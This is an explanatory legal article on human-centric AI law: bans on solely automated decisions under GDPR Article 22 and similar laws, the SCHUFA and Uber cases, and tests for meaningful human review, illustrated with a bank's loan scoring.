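# Human-centric AI as a legal principle: human decisions, the right to refuse AI, and human oversight

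## What "human-centric" means when a law says it

Human-centric AI is the principle that artificial intelligence should serve people and stay under their control. The phrase comes from ethics guidelines and now appears in legislation. The European Union put it in the first article of its AI Act in 2024, and Vietnam made it a basic principle of its AI law in 2025. Kazakhstan adopted a near equivalent, "the priority of human well-being", the same year. Lawmakers have tied three more specific ideas to the principle: that a human must make certain decisions, that a person may refuse to deal with an AI system and still get the service, and that people must supervise systems whose errors could do serious harm. How far any of this binds a company depends on the type of clause that contains it.

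### A bank, a loan and a piece of software

Suppose a bank uses software to decide on consumer loans. An applicant enters their income, existing debts and payment history, the software returns a score, and the bank turns down everyone below a threshold. Each refusal is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software produces, with or without a human step afterwards. Much of the law depends on whether an employee studies every score, glances at a few, or sees none of them.

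Not all such software is AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model that has learned from past loans who is likely to default fits this definition. A program that rejects everyone earning less than a fixed sum also gives applicants an automated decision, but it probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

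The Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. If the bank buys its scoring model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. Loan scoring is one of the listed uses. According to the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a system that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk even if it only supports someone else's decision on a consumer loan or mortgage, so a bank cannot avoid the category by adding a loan officer. Software that values a house offered as collateral falls outside the category, as does software that sorts customers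 for marketing, provided the sorting plays no part in judging their credit. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes a further exception for fraud detection and describes the Commission's guidelines as a draft open to consultation.

The bank also has time before the high-risk rules apply. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, they apply to uses such as loan scoring from 2 December 2027. A private bank whose model is already in service by then comes under the rules only if the model's design later changes significantly.

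### Aims, bans, duties and rights

A legislator can state human-centric AI as an aim, or use the idea to forbid an act, impose a duty or grant a right. Bans, duties and rights are directly enforceable because they specify what a particular person must not do, must do or may demand.

Article 5 of the AI Act, for instance, bans AI systems that exploit someone's social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A bank that used software to steer people in financial trouble into ruinous loans would risk breaking this ban. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures for the AI literacy of their staff, though the 2026 amendment softened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to supporting its development. Article 7 of Kazakhstan's law gives users a right to information when an AI system helps to make a decision about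 them. They may demand to know how the automated processing works, what its consequences are and whether they can object.

An authority cannot enforce an aim in the same way. Under the amended AI Act, member states must set penalties for "any infringement of this Regulation by operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain. Article 1 states the purpose of the Regulation but does not require operators to do anything, so a bank, for example, cannot infringe it.

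Aims still have slower effects, because EU courts interpret a doubtful provision in the light of the objectives of the act it belongs to. Say the bank adds an assistant that shows applicants how each answer would affect their chances. Under the Commission's examples, such a tool is not high-risk as long as it takes no part in the credit assessment. If the bank began to feed the assistant's records into the score, a court might have to decide whether the tool had become high-risk, and it would consider the Act's purpose among other things.

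Legislators also use aims. The 2026 amendment orders the Commission to write new requirements for AI in machinery and, in doing so, to "take into account the objectives" of the AI Act. It also bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. The amendment's recitals justify the ban as a way of pursuing the Act's objectives.

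### Three aim clauses

The European Commission's *Article 1*, a page of its online guide to the AI Act, states that the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. This clause favours the use of AI, provided that the AI is human-centric and trustworthy. The Act does not define "human-centric", although Article 3 defines 68 other terms. The closest it comes to an explanation is a recital stating that AI should be "a tool for people" with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being.

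Article 1 alone does not stop the bank from using software to refuse every loan, or require it to employ loan officers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a data protection law that the AI Act leaves in place, does restrict the bank. Article 1 might even help the bank. The Act is partly meant to stop member states from creating their own barriers to AI systems, so a government that wanted a human to decide every loan would first have to show that EU law allows this requirement.

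Vietnam's wording is much stronger. In the English translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the government news portal VGP, Article 4 begins with the requirement to be human-centric and continues, "Artificial intelligence shall serve humans and shall not replace human authority and responsibility." Taken literally, this would prohibit software from making lending decisions on its own. The rest of the law suggests a milder reading. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that generate decisions, and Article 4 also requires that humans be able to intervene in "all decisions and actions" of AI systems, which makes sense only if such systems may make decisions. Article 27 then repeats the rule against replacing human authority for state management and public services, and makes the official responsible for reviewing the system's results. Much of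 Article 27 would be unnecessary if Article 4 already required a human decision from everyone.

So a private bank in Vietnam probably does not need a person to decide each loan. Its firm obligations are in other articles. Article 7 forbids anyone to obstruct, disable or falsify the human oversight mechanisms that the law prescribes. If loan scoring is high-risk, which depends on a list that the Prime Minister issues, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene, and the bank must maintain that ability while the system runs. Under Article 29, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the regulations, the deployer must first compensate the injured party and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. Financial systems already running on 1 March 2026, when the law took effect, have eighteen months to comply.

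Article 4 may still have legal force. Its language is mandatory, and Article 29 provides for sanctions against violations of "this Law" without exempting the principles, so a Vietnamese authority could try to rely on it. It would be hard to say who had broken Article 4, though, because the subject of its sentence on human authority is artificial intelligence, not a company. In *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, Le and Do see in the statute the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become a model elsewhere, and find that Article 4 mirrors the European emphasis on human-centric design. But the Vietnamese law puts the phrase in a different context, in the same clause as national interests and national security.

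In an unofficial English translation, Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves unclear whose free will it protects. Article 4 lists "freedom of will in making decisions" among the principles of state regulation. Article 9 makes human beings, with their lives, rights and freedoms, the highest value in the creation and operation of AI systems, and requires the preservation of human autonomy and free will in decision-making. If these clauses protect the loan officer's free will, the bank would have to leave its staff free to depart from the score. If they protect the applicant's, they are about manipulation, such as software that pressures people into borrowing more than they intended, and have no bearing on how the bank reaches its own decision.

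The text does not settle the matter, but it makes a general ban on automated decisions unlikely, because Article 17 recognises a class of highly autonomous systems whose decisions no human can correct and leaves the special rules for them to other laws. Article 9 also does not specify who must preserve people's free will. By contrast, Article 8 obliges the owner, possessor or user of a system to keep it under continuous control, each according to their role, and a regulator could enforce that duty against the bank. The law also grants rights to "users", including a right to refuse to interact with an AI system, but it defines users as people who use a system to perform a function or task. That definition fits the loan officer better than the applicant, although Article 7 assumes that some users are people the system helps to make decisions about.

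### From ethics guidelines to statute

The GDPR of 2016 already contained rights concerning decisions made by machines alone. The term "human-centric" entered EU AI policy later and separately, through an expert group that the Commission set up in 2018. *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Krištofík, 2026) traces it to the group's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which presented the human-centric approach as a condition of public trust. The guidelines' glossary describes the approach as an effort to keep human values central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI, by respecting fundamental rights and human dignity. The definition gives human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status" and also covers the natural environment, other living beings and future generations.

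The guidelines were not binding. The first of their seven principles, human agency and oversight, means that AI should be a tool that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and works in a way that humans can control. In October 2020 the heads of state and government in the European Council endorsed the goal of leading the world in "secure, trustworthy and ethical" AI, and the European Parliament asked for a legal framework of ethical principles. The AI Act cites both, and its recitals include all seven principles but still describe them as non-binding. Article 1 uses the guidelines' term "human-centric" without the definition they gave it.

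### Krištofík's objection

Krištofík sees a deeper problem than the missing definition. In his view, the human-centric approach opposes the human, a rational and self-determining holder of rights, to the machine, an external tool that the human must keep under control. He considers this view outdated, because people now make choices and work within networks that include software. He also considers it narrow. He thinks it models the "human" on the property-owning individual of liberal thought, overlooks groups who do not fit that model, and considers the environment only as the "human ecosystem". Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, has called the approach "anachronistic" and "trivially true".

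If the law is written as though one sovereign person controls a tool, Krištofík argues, it will require a kind of control that is nearly impossible to achieve over opaque machine-learning systems. Krištofík would instead interpret the duty of oversight as accountability spread across everyone involved, with transparency obligations on developers, continuous monitoring, and an understanding of the system that many people share. In the bank example, this means looking for control with the vendor that chose the training data and the managers who set the threshold, rather than with the officer who signs the refusal, because they made those choices long before the officer saw the file.

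That last point is a good one, and it does not depend on the philosophy. But the definition Krištofík attacks already covers the environment and other living beings, and Article 1 lists environmental protection among the things the Act must protect. He answers that these matter there only insofar as they sustain humans. Yet he also wants to keep dignity, autonomy and fundamental rights, so he disagrees more with the justification for the rules than with their content. His practical proposals would also fit within the present Act, which already includes requirements for providers, transparency rules and monitoring after a system reaches the market. Shared accountability also creates a problem for a person refused a loan, who needs somebody in particular to answer for the decision. In a network, the bank and the vendor can each blame the other. Vietnam's liability rule addresses this by making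 the deployer pay first.

Governments are talking more about human control. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to reach a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: that AI does what people want and they can step in when it goes wrong; that developers disclose risks and incidents; that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and that the technology serves good ends and is kept from bad actors. The proposal responds to a fear of AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a very different problem from a refused loan. It is so far only an aim, so the bank's applicant could not rely on it.

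Such an applicant needs to know who must make the decision, whether they may refuse to have software judge the application and still have it considered, and how the bank's staff must supervise the system while it runs.

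## Rules that forbid decisions by a machine alone

The strictest laws on who must decide forbid an organisation to make an important decision about a person by machine alone. This ban is one form of human decision priority, the legal rule that a human must take, or be able to overturn, certain decisions that a machine could make. The EU's version is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It covers automated decisions of every kind and doesn't mention AI, so it includes decisions made by simple rule-based programs that the AI Act leaves out.

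### The parts of Article 22

Article 22 gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case on its meaning is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the company involved. According to the Court, Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has effects of the required kind.

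The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, partly because recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". The result of a calculation can qualify, as can a formal act such as a letter of refusal.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". For the refusal of a particular applicant to count as a human decision, a person has to take part in that refusal. It is not enough that people designed the software, chose the data and set the threshold. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that lawyers widely read "solely" as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux define this as a person whose contribution the process needs in order to produce a decision.

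A decision has legal effects if it changes a person's rights or legal status, as when an authority withdraws a benefit. People generally have no right to a loan, so refusing one usually has no legal effects, but the refusal can still affect the applicant as much as a loss of rights would. Recital 71 gives two examples of decisions with such serious effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

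The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Our bank would probably try the contract exception. It would then have to explain why an automated decision is necessary and not just cheaper, which is hard if a loan officer could reach an equally good decision in reasonable time.

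Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The Court held that these include the same three rights, sound statistical methods, and measures against error and discrimination. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. A bank could not base an automated refusal on an applicant's medical history unless the applicant had explicitly consented or a law allowed it for reasons of substantial public interest.

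A ban on decisions by a machine alone therefore often becomes a right to have a person review the decision afterwards. How well the ban protects people depends on how easily organisations can qualify for its exceptions.

### A ban, or a right that someone must invoke

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 banned decisions made by a machine alone or only gave people a right to object to them. The second reading was based on the article's use of the word "right" and its place in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object to data processing. Under that reading, a bank could refuse ten thousand online applicants by machine and would have to stop only for those who objected. Most would never object, since few people know how a bank reached its decision.

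If Article 22 is a ban, the bank needs an exception before it refuses anyone, and a data protection authority can act even if no applicant has complained.

The structure of the article favours reading it as a ban. If people had to invoke the right, their silence would already allow an automated decision, so an exception for explicit consent would be odd. The safeguards also support a ban, because they let people demand human intervention when an exception applies. If the main rule gave people only the power to ask for a human, it would protect them hardly more than its exceptions do.

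The EU's data protection authorities took this view in guidelines in 2018, and the CJEU confirmed it in 2023. The court held that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if nobody invokes it individually.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders and other businesses with information on people's creditworthiness. It calculates scores for how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. To calculate a score, it assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has.

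A lender turned down a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her what her score was and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors went into the score and how much weight each had. It also said that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions.

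OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether the automated calculation of a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

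The CJEU concluded that calculating a credit score is already a decision that significantly affects the applicant where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit. SCHUFA's position had some basis, since a score is only a probability and a bank is free to lend to someone with a poor one. But the Wiesbaden court had found that when consumers applied for loans, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

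The Court supported this by considering what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but OQ could not have claimed it from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision. She might have claimed it from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how an outside agency calculates its scores. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would use it to get around Article 22.

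An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs an exception. The Wiesbaden court looked to German law, which allows businesses to use credit scores on certain conditions. For instance, the score must be based on a scientifically recognised statistical method and cannot rely on address data alone. But the German provision regulates only the use of a score, not its calculation, and the court seriously doubted that it was compatible with Article 22. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the German exemption applied. The CJEU had meanwhile ruled that a national law authorising automated decisions must still respect the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing.

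The judgment is awkward for credit agencies because whether they have made a decision depends on how the lender uses their score. If an agency sells the same score to one bank that follows it without question and another that treats it as one factor among many, it has made a decision in the first case and probably not in the second. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Agencies may reasonably complain about that, but it seems a smaller problem than leaving applicants with nobody who can explain a refusal.

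### A clerk and a cut-off

The bank could have a clerk open each file, read the score, reject every applicant below the cut-off and sign the letter.

If the score comes from an outside agency, SCHUFA largely settles the matter. The banks in that case almost always followed the score, and the clerk's bank relies on its score even more heavily. The agency has therefore made an automated decision. The clerk's signature doesn't change this, because the Court looked at the score's influence and not at who sent the letter.

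The law is less clear if the bank calculates the score itself. The Court was worried about a three-party arrangement in which one party has the information and another has the duty to provide it. A bank that does its own scoring has both. A court could extend SCHUFA to the bank's internal score, but it wouldn't need to, because it could ask whether the refusal itself was based solely on automated processing. If the clerk never departs from the cut-off, the bank would struggle to show that it wasn't. Under Baum and Laux's definition, this clerk is in the loop because no letter goes out without a signature, however routine. Legally, though, the clerk's role looks like token involvement, a human step that exists on paper but cannot or does not change the outcome.

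The bank could let the clerk make a real decision, with the whole file to read and the authority to lend to someone below the cutoff. Or it could admit that the decision is automated, rely on an exception and provide the required safeguards. The applicant may have more rights in the second case, because Article 22 lets people contest automated decisions but gives them no right to contest a loan officer's decision, even if the officer is careless or prejudiced.

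### What the applicant may learn

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. The CJEU addressed this problem in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract in Austria. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts, a phone company refused to conclude or extend a contract worth €10 a month because the customer, CK, had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The refusal puzzled CK, whose credit score was good, and she took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority.

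The Court ruled that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. In the loan example, the bank might tell an applicant that they would have passed with two fewer missed payments.

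The ruling also addressed trade secrecy, on which SCHUFA had relied. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's to decide what must be disclosed. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

This makes the explanation more useful to applicants and less threatening to companies than full disclosure of the model would be. The GDPR guarantees information about the logic of a decision at least where the decision counts as automated under Article 22. If a person really decides, the applicant may have a weaker claim to know how the score was produced.

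### Uzbekistan and Russia

Uzbekistan adopted a shorter ban in a law of 21 January 2026 that amends its Law on Informatization. The law bans relying solely on the conclusions of AI systems when making "legally significant decisions related to human rights and freedoms", according to *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on the government portal gov.uz. The news site Kun.uz, reporting from the Ministry of Justice, describes the scope slightly more widely, as decisions that have legal consequences or affect rights and freedoms. It adds that a human must be involved in these decisions.

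The Uzbek rule goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect. Neither account mentions an exception for contracts or consent, so an Uzbek citizen apparently cannot agree to a decision by AI alone. The rule is narrower in other respects. The law defines AI by its ability to imitate human knowledge and skills and to learn independently, which excludes a simple program that rejects everyone below a fixed income. It is also unclear whether refusing a private loan is a "legally significant" decision. The GDPR avoids that problem by also covering decisions with similarly significant effects.

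The ban also seems to lack a penalty of its own. The law's fines of up to 41.2 million soums and confiscation of equipment apply to unlawfully processing or spreading personal data with the help of AI. A bank that processed applicants' data lawfully but used a model alone to refuse them loans would break the ban, but would not obviously commit that offence. An applicant might still use the ban to challenge the refusal, if a court accepted that it covers loans.

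Russia's ban is much older than recent AI laws. Article 16 of its personal data law, Federal Law 152-FZ, forbids decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal data if they have legal consequences for a person or otherwise affect their rights and legitimate interests. The ban does not apply if the person consents in writing, or if a federal law permits the decision and protects the person's rights. There is no exception for contracts, so a Russian bank, unlike one in the EU, cannot argue that it needs automation in order to lend. A company that makes such decisions must also explain how it reaches them and consider objections.

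A Russian law firm's guide, *Закон об ИИ в России* ("The AI law in Russia"), describes written consent as practically impossible to obtain where AI is involved. If so, Article 16 is close to an absolute ban for companies without a special law to rely on. The guide considers the protection in an AI bill published on 18 March 2026 noticeably weaker. The bill would require organisations to inform people about decisions made by AI and would let them appeal, ask for an explanation and have a human review the decision. It would not forbid such decisions. The firm thinks the bill also lacks procedural guarantees, such as standards for how explainable a decision must be. The planned start date is 1 September 2027.

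### Decisions reserved to people

All the rules so far depend on whether a machine decided alone. Some newer laws reserve specific decisions for humans, regardless of what the contract says or the person has agreed to.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through an app, such as drivers and couriers. Under Article 10, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker to the same degree. The rule also protects the self-employed, who make up much of the workforce on these platforms. A platform may still use software to look for fraud, but a person must decide whether to close an account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

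Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a platform can deactivate a driver's account automatically if it shows that this is necessary for its contract with the driver. The driver then gets a human review only afterwards, on request. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make the decision before the account is deactivated, which matters to a driver who could otherwise lose a week's income while waiting for a review.

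Italy's general law on AI, Law 132/2025, reserves certain decisions for judges and medical professionals. Article 15 leaves judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting rulings. A judge may use software to search case law but may not let it determine which witness to believe. Article 7 allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but leaves the decision to medical professionals.

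The Italian rules are stricter than Article 22 about who decides, since any bank employee can satisfy Article 22 but only a judge can satisfy Article 15. They also remove Article 22's exceptions by reserving the decision to a person. But they are no stricter about how that person decides, and do nothing to ensure that the person thinks about the decision. A doctor who accepts every suggestion on the screen has formally taken each decision, just as the clerk has signed each letter.

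### Britain's new rule

While these laws extend or strengthen the ban, the United Kingdom has largely given it up. It kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced Article 22 of that version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, an organisation may make significant decisions by machine alone on almost any of the usual legal grounds for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. Previously, it could do so only under three exceptions.

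The old ban now applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data. In all other cases, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so these rules still apply when a person signs off a decision only as a formality.

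A British bank can therefore use a machine to refuse loans without showing that this is necessary. Its applicants have roughly the same remedies as applicants in the EU whose bank relies on the contract exception. In effect, the UK Parliament has chosen the reading of Article 22 that the CJEU rejected, under which a person has to ask for human involvement.

### The proposed rewrite in the EU

The European Commission proposed a more modest change on 19 November 2025. It would amend the GDPR as part of a package known as the data omnibus, which is separate from the AI Act amendment that became law in July 2026. The draft would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions in Article 22 with a rule that a decision may be based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies.

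AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is moving away from a general ban. The new wording sounds more like a permission, but "only where" still forbids everything outside the list, which has the same three items as before. If the Commission had changed nothing else, a court could have kept treating Article 22 as a ban.

The more important change is to the contract exception. Under the Commission's draft, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Today, a loan applicant can argue that the bank had no need to automate because its loan officers could decide equally well. That argument would no longer be enough. The bank would still have to show some kind of necessity, but every lender has to decide whether to lend, so it is hard to see which loan decisions would fail the test.

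Member states were divided about this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early compromise between governments in the Council because it appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A later draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated on 21 May, did rewrite the article but restored the "right not to be subject". It also moved the sentence about human alternatives from the article to recital 38. Under that recital, the possibility of a human decision still "does not prevent" the organisation from automating, but an organisation choosing between equally effective automated solutions should now take the less intrusive one.

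Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, considers this a loss. He regards the sentence as the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22 and notes that a recital can influence interpretation but is not binding as an article is. The May draft also asks the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, to write guidelines on the criteria for such decisions. Barczentewicz expects the Board to read any new freedom narrowly, as he thinks it has done before. Someone who wants to keep the ban would find that reassuring. In either case, much would depend on how much weight courts gave the sentence in the recital.

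On 21 October 2026 the governments' ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers the proposed changes for personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention Article 22. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). Germany had wanted, among other things, a prior assessment of the package's effects. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl reports it expects to settle in February. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in the Parliament. Until the two sides agree on a text,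 Article 22 applies as it stands.

A European Trade Union Institute study examined how the Commission's version would work in practice. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. In one, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

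The researchers argue that Uber would have had a better defence under the Commission's draft. It could have conceded that the decisions were automated but claimed that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if a human could have done the work. That seems right, but a court would still have had to agree that the automation was necessary, and the drivers would have kept their right to human intervention.

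The researchers are also concerned that workers could find it harder to obtain evidence. In a related case, six drivers used GDPR access requests to find out how Uber's systems affected their work, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the company to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. The Commission's proposal would make it easier for companies to refuse such requests when a worker's purpose is something other than data protection, such as preparing an employment dispute. A person refused a loan could face the same obstacle when asking for the explanation that CK won. The Council's May draft is more careful because the company would have to show that the request was made with abusive intent.

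Once a member state has put the Platform Work Directive into national law, a platform there must have a human close a driver's account, even if it can show that automation was necessary. Loan applicants have no equivalent protection, so a wider contract exception would affect them more than the drivers.

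## What counts as a decision made by a human

A company can try to avoid the rules on fully automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" at the end. Lawmakers, regulators and courts therefore have to settle how much the employee must do for a decision to count as human. Most look for meaningful human involvement, which means that someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome takes part in the decision.

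The same elements recur across the tests below, though the wording varies. A reviewer needs access to the evidence, since a loan officer who sees only a score has nothing to check it against. The reviewer also needs to understand what the system measures and where it goes wrong, and to have the authority to reach a different result. The review takes time, but none of the tests sets a minimum. The organisation needs a record of what the reviewer did, or it will struggle to prove that a real review took place.

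### Britain's draft criteria

On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on what "meaningful human involvement" means in the new British rules, and it took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026). According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the regulator will keep its previous guidance until it finalises the new version, which will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI.

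The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out criteria for human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). A reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data behind the decision. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, so if a bank's loan officer checked one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen would still be solely automated. The bank should also record how the officer took part.

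For a decision to count as made by a human, the review must come before the organisation applies it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the organisation is deciding, from human intervention, a review that a person can demand after a solely automated decision. If a bank sets credit limits automatically and its staff look at a case only when a customer complains, the bank offers human intervention, but its original decisions remain solely automated. Whoever handles the complaint should have authority and training similar to those needed for human involvement, and should consider any new evidence from the customer. The ICO also wants organisations to track the results of these reviews, because frequent reversals may mean that the system performs badly.

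In one of the ICO's examples, an attendance system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement, although the manager in the example neither asks the employee for an explanation nor looks at anything besides the clocking-in data. This fairly low standard may be enough for a warning about lateness, where the facts are simple, but it would be a poor model for a dismissal.

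The draft is also lenient towards fixed rules. In the ICO's view, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. A shop's payment system that rejects certain cards just applies a choice that a person made in advance. It is unclear whether a program that rejects every loan applicant below a fixed income makes a decision in this sense. The bank's managers chose the rule, as the shop did, but the ICO also holds that designing a system does not count as human involvement. The point about design seems more relevant to a loan, because nobody has looked at the applicant's circumstances and the refusal matters far more than a rejected card.

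Practice seems to lag behind the criteria. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An article on recruitment from the legal publisher Chambers quotes the regulator's view that organisations will need more safeguards than its evidence suggests they have in place.

### What Uber's reviewers lacked

The court that faulted Uber's reviews of its deactivated drivers considered whether the reviewers had information and authority, as the ICO does. It also objected that nobody had heard the drivers' side. The ICO's criteria do not require reviewers to hear the affected person's side before the decision.

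Such a hearing can matter a great deal. Uber suspended some drivers after its systems flagged them for taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares, according to a report on Euronext. A detour around a closed road might look much the same in the data, and the easiest way to tell the difference is to ask the driver.

In a much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority announced in August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about these decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority CNIL, traces the case to a complaint that CNIL received in 2020 from the association La Ligue des droits de l'Homme, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically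 suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Uber disputes part of this. It told reporters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Whether a person or a computer closed the accounts of low-rated drivers is a question of fact. The dispute over temporary suspensions is partly about timing, because a review before permanent deactivation comes too late for a driver the system has already suspended. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*,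 2026).

Verdier's position fits the ICO's view that human involvement has to come before the decision takes effect. Still, a company that suspects fraud in progress has some reason to act before an employee can review the case, even though the driver loses income in the meantime. The Board says Uber has stopped the practices. Uber has appealed against the fine.

### Why California exempts reviewed systems

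California's privacy regulations make human involvement a way out of the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote them for "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the rest of the definition. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". For there to be human involvement, a reviewer must:

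- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If a lender's loan officers meet all three conditions, the lender is not using automated decision-making technology in the legal sense. The regulations then do not require the lender to notify applicants in advance, give them access to information about the technology, or let them opt out.

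The second condition is stricter than the ICO's lateness example. A manager who looked only at the clocking-in data would not meet the condition if, say, the personnel file contained a doctor's note that explained the late arrivals.

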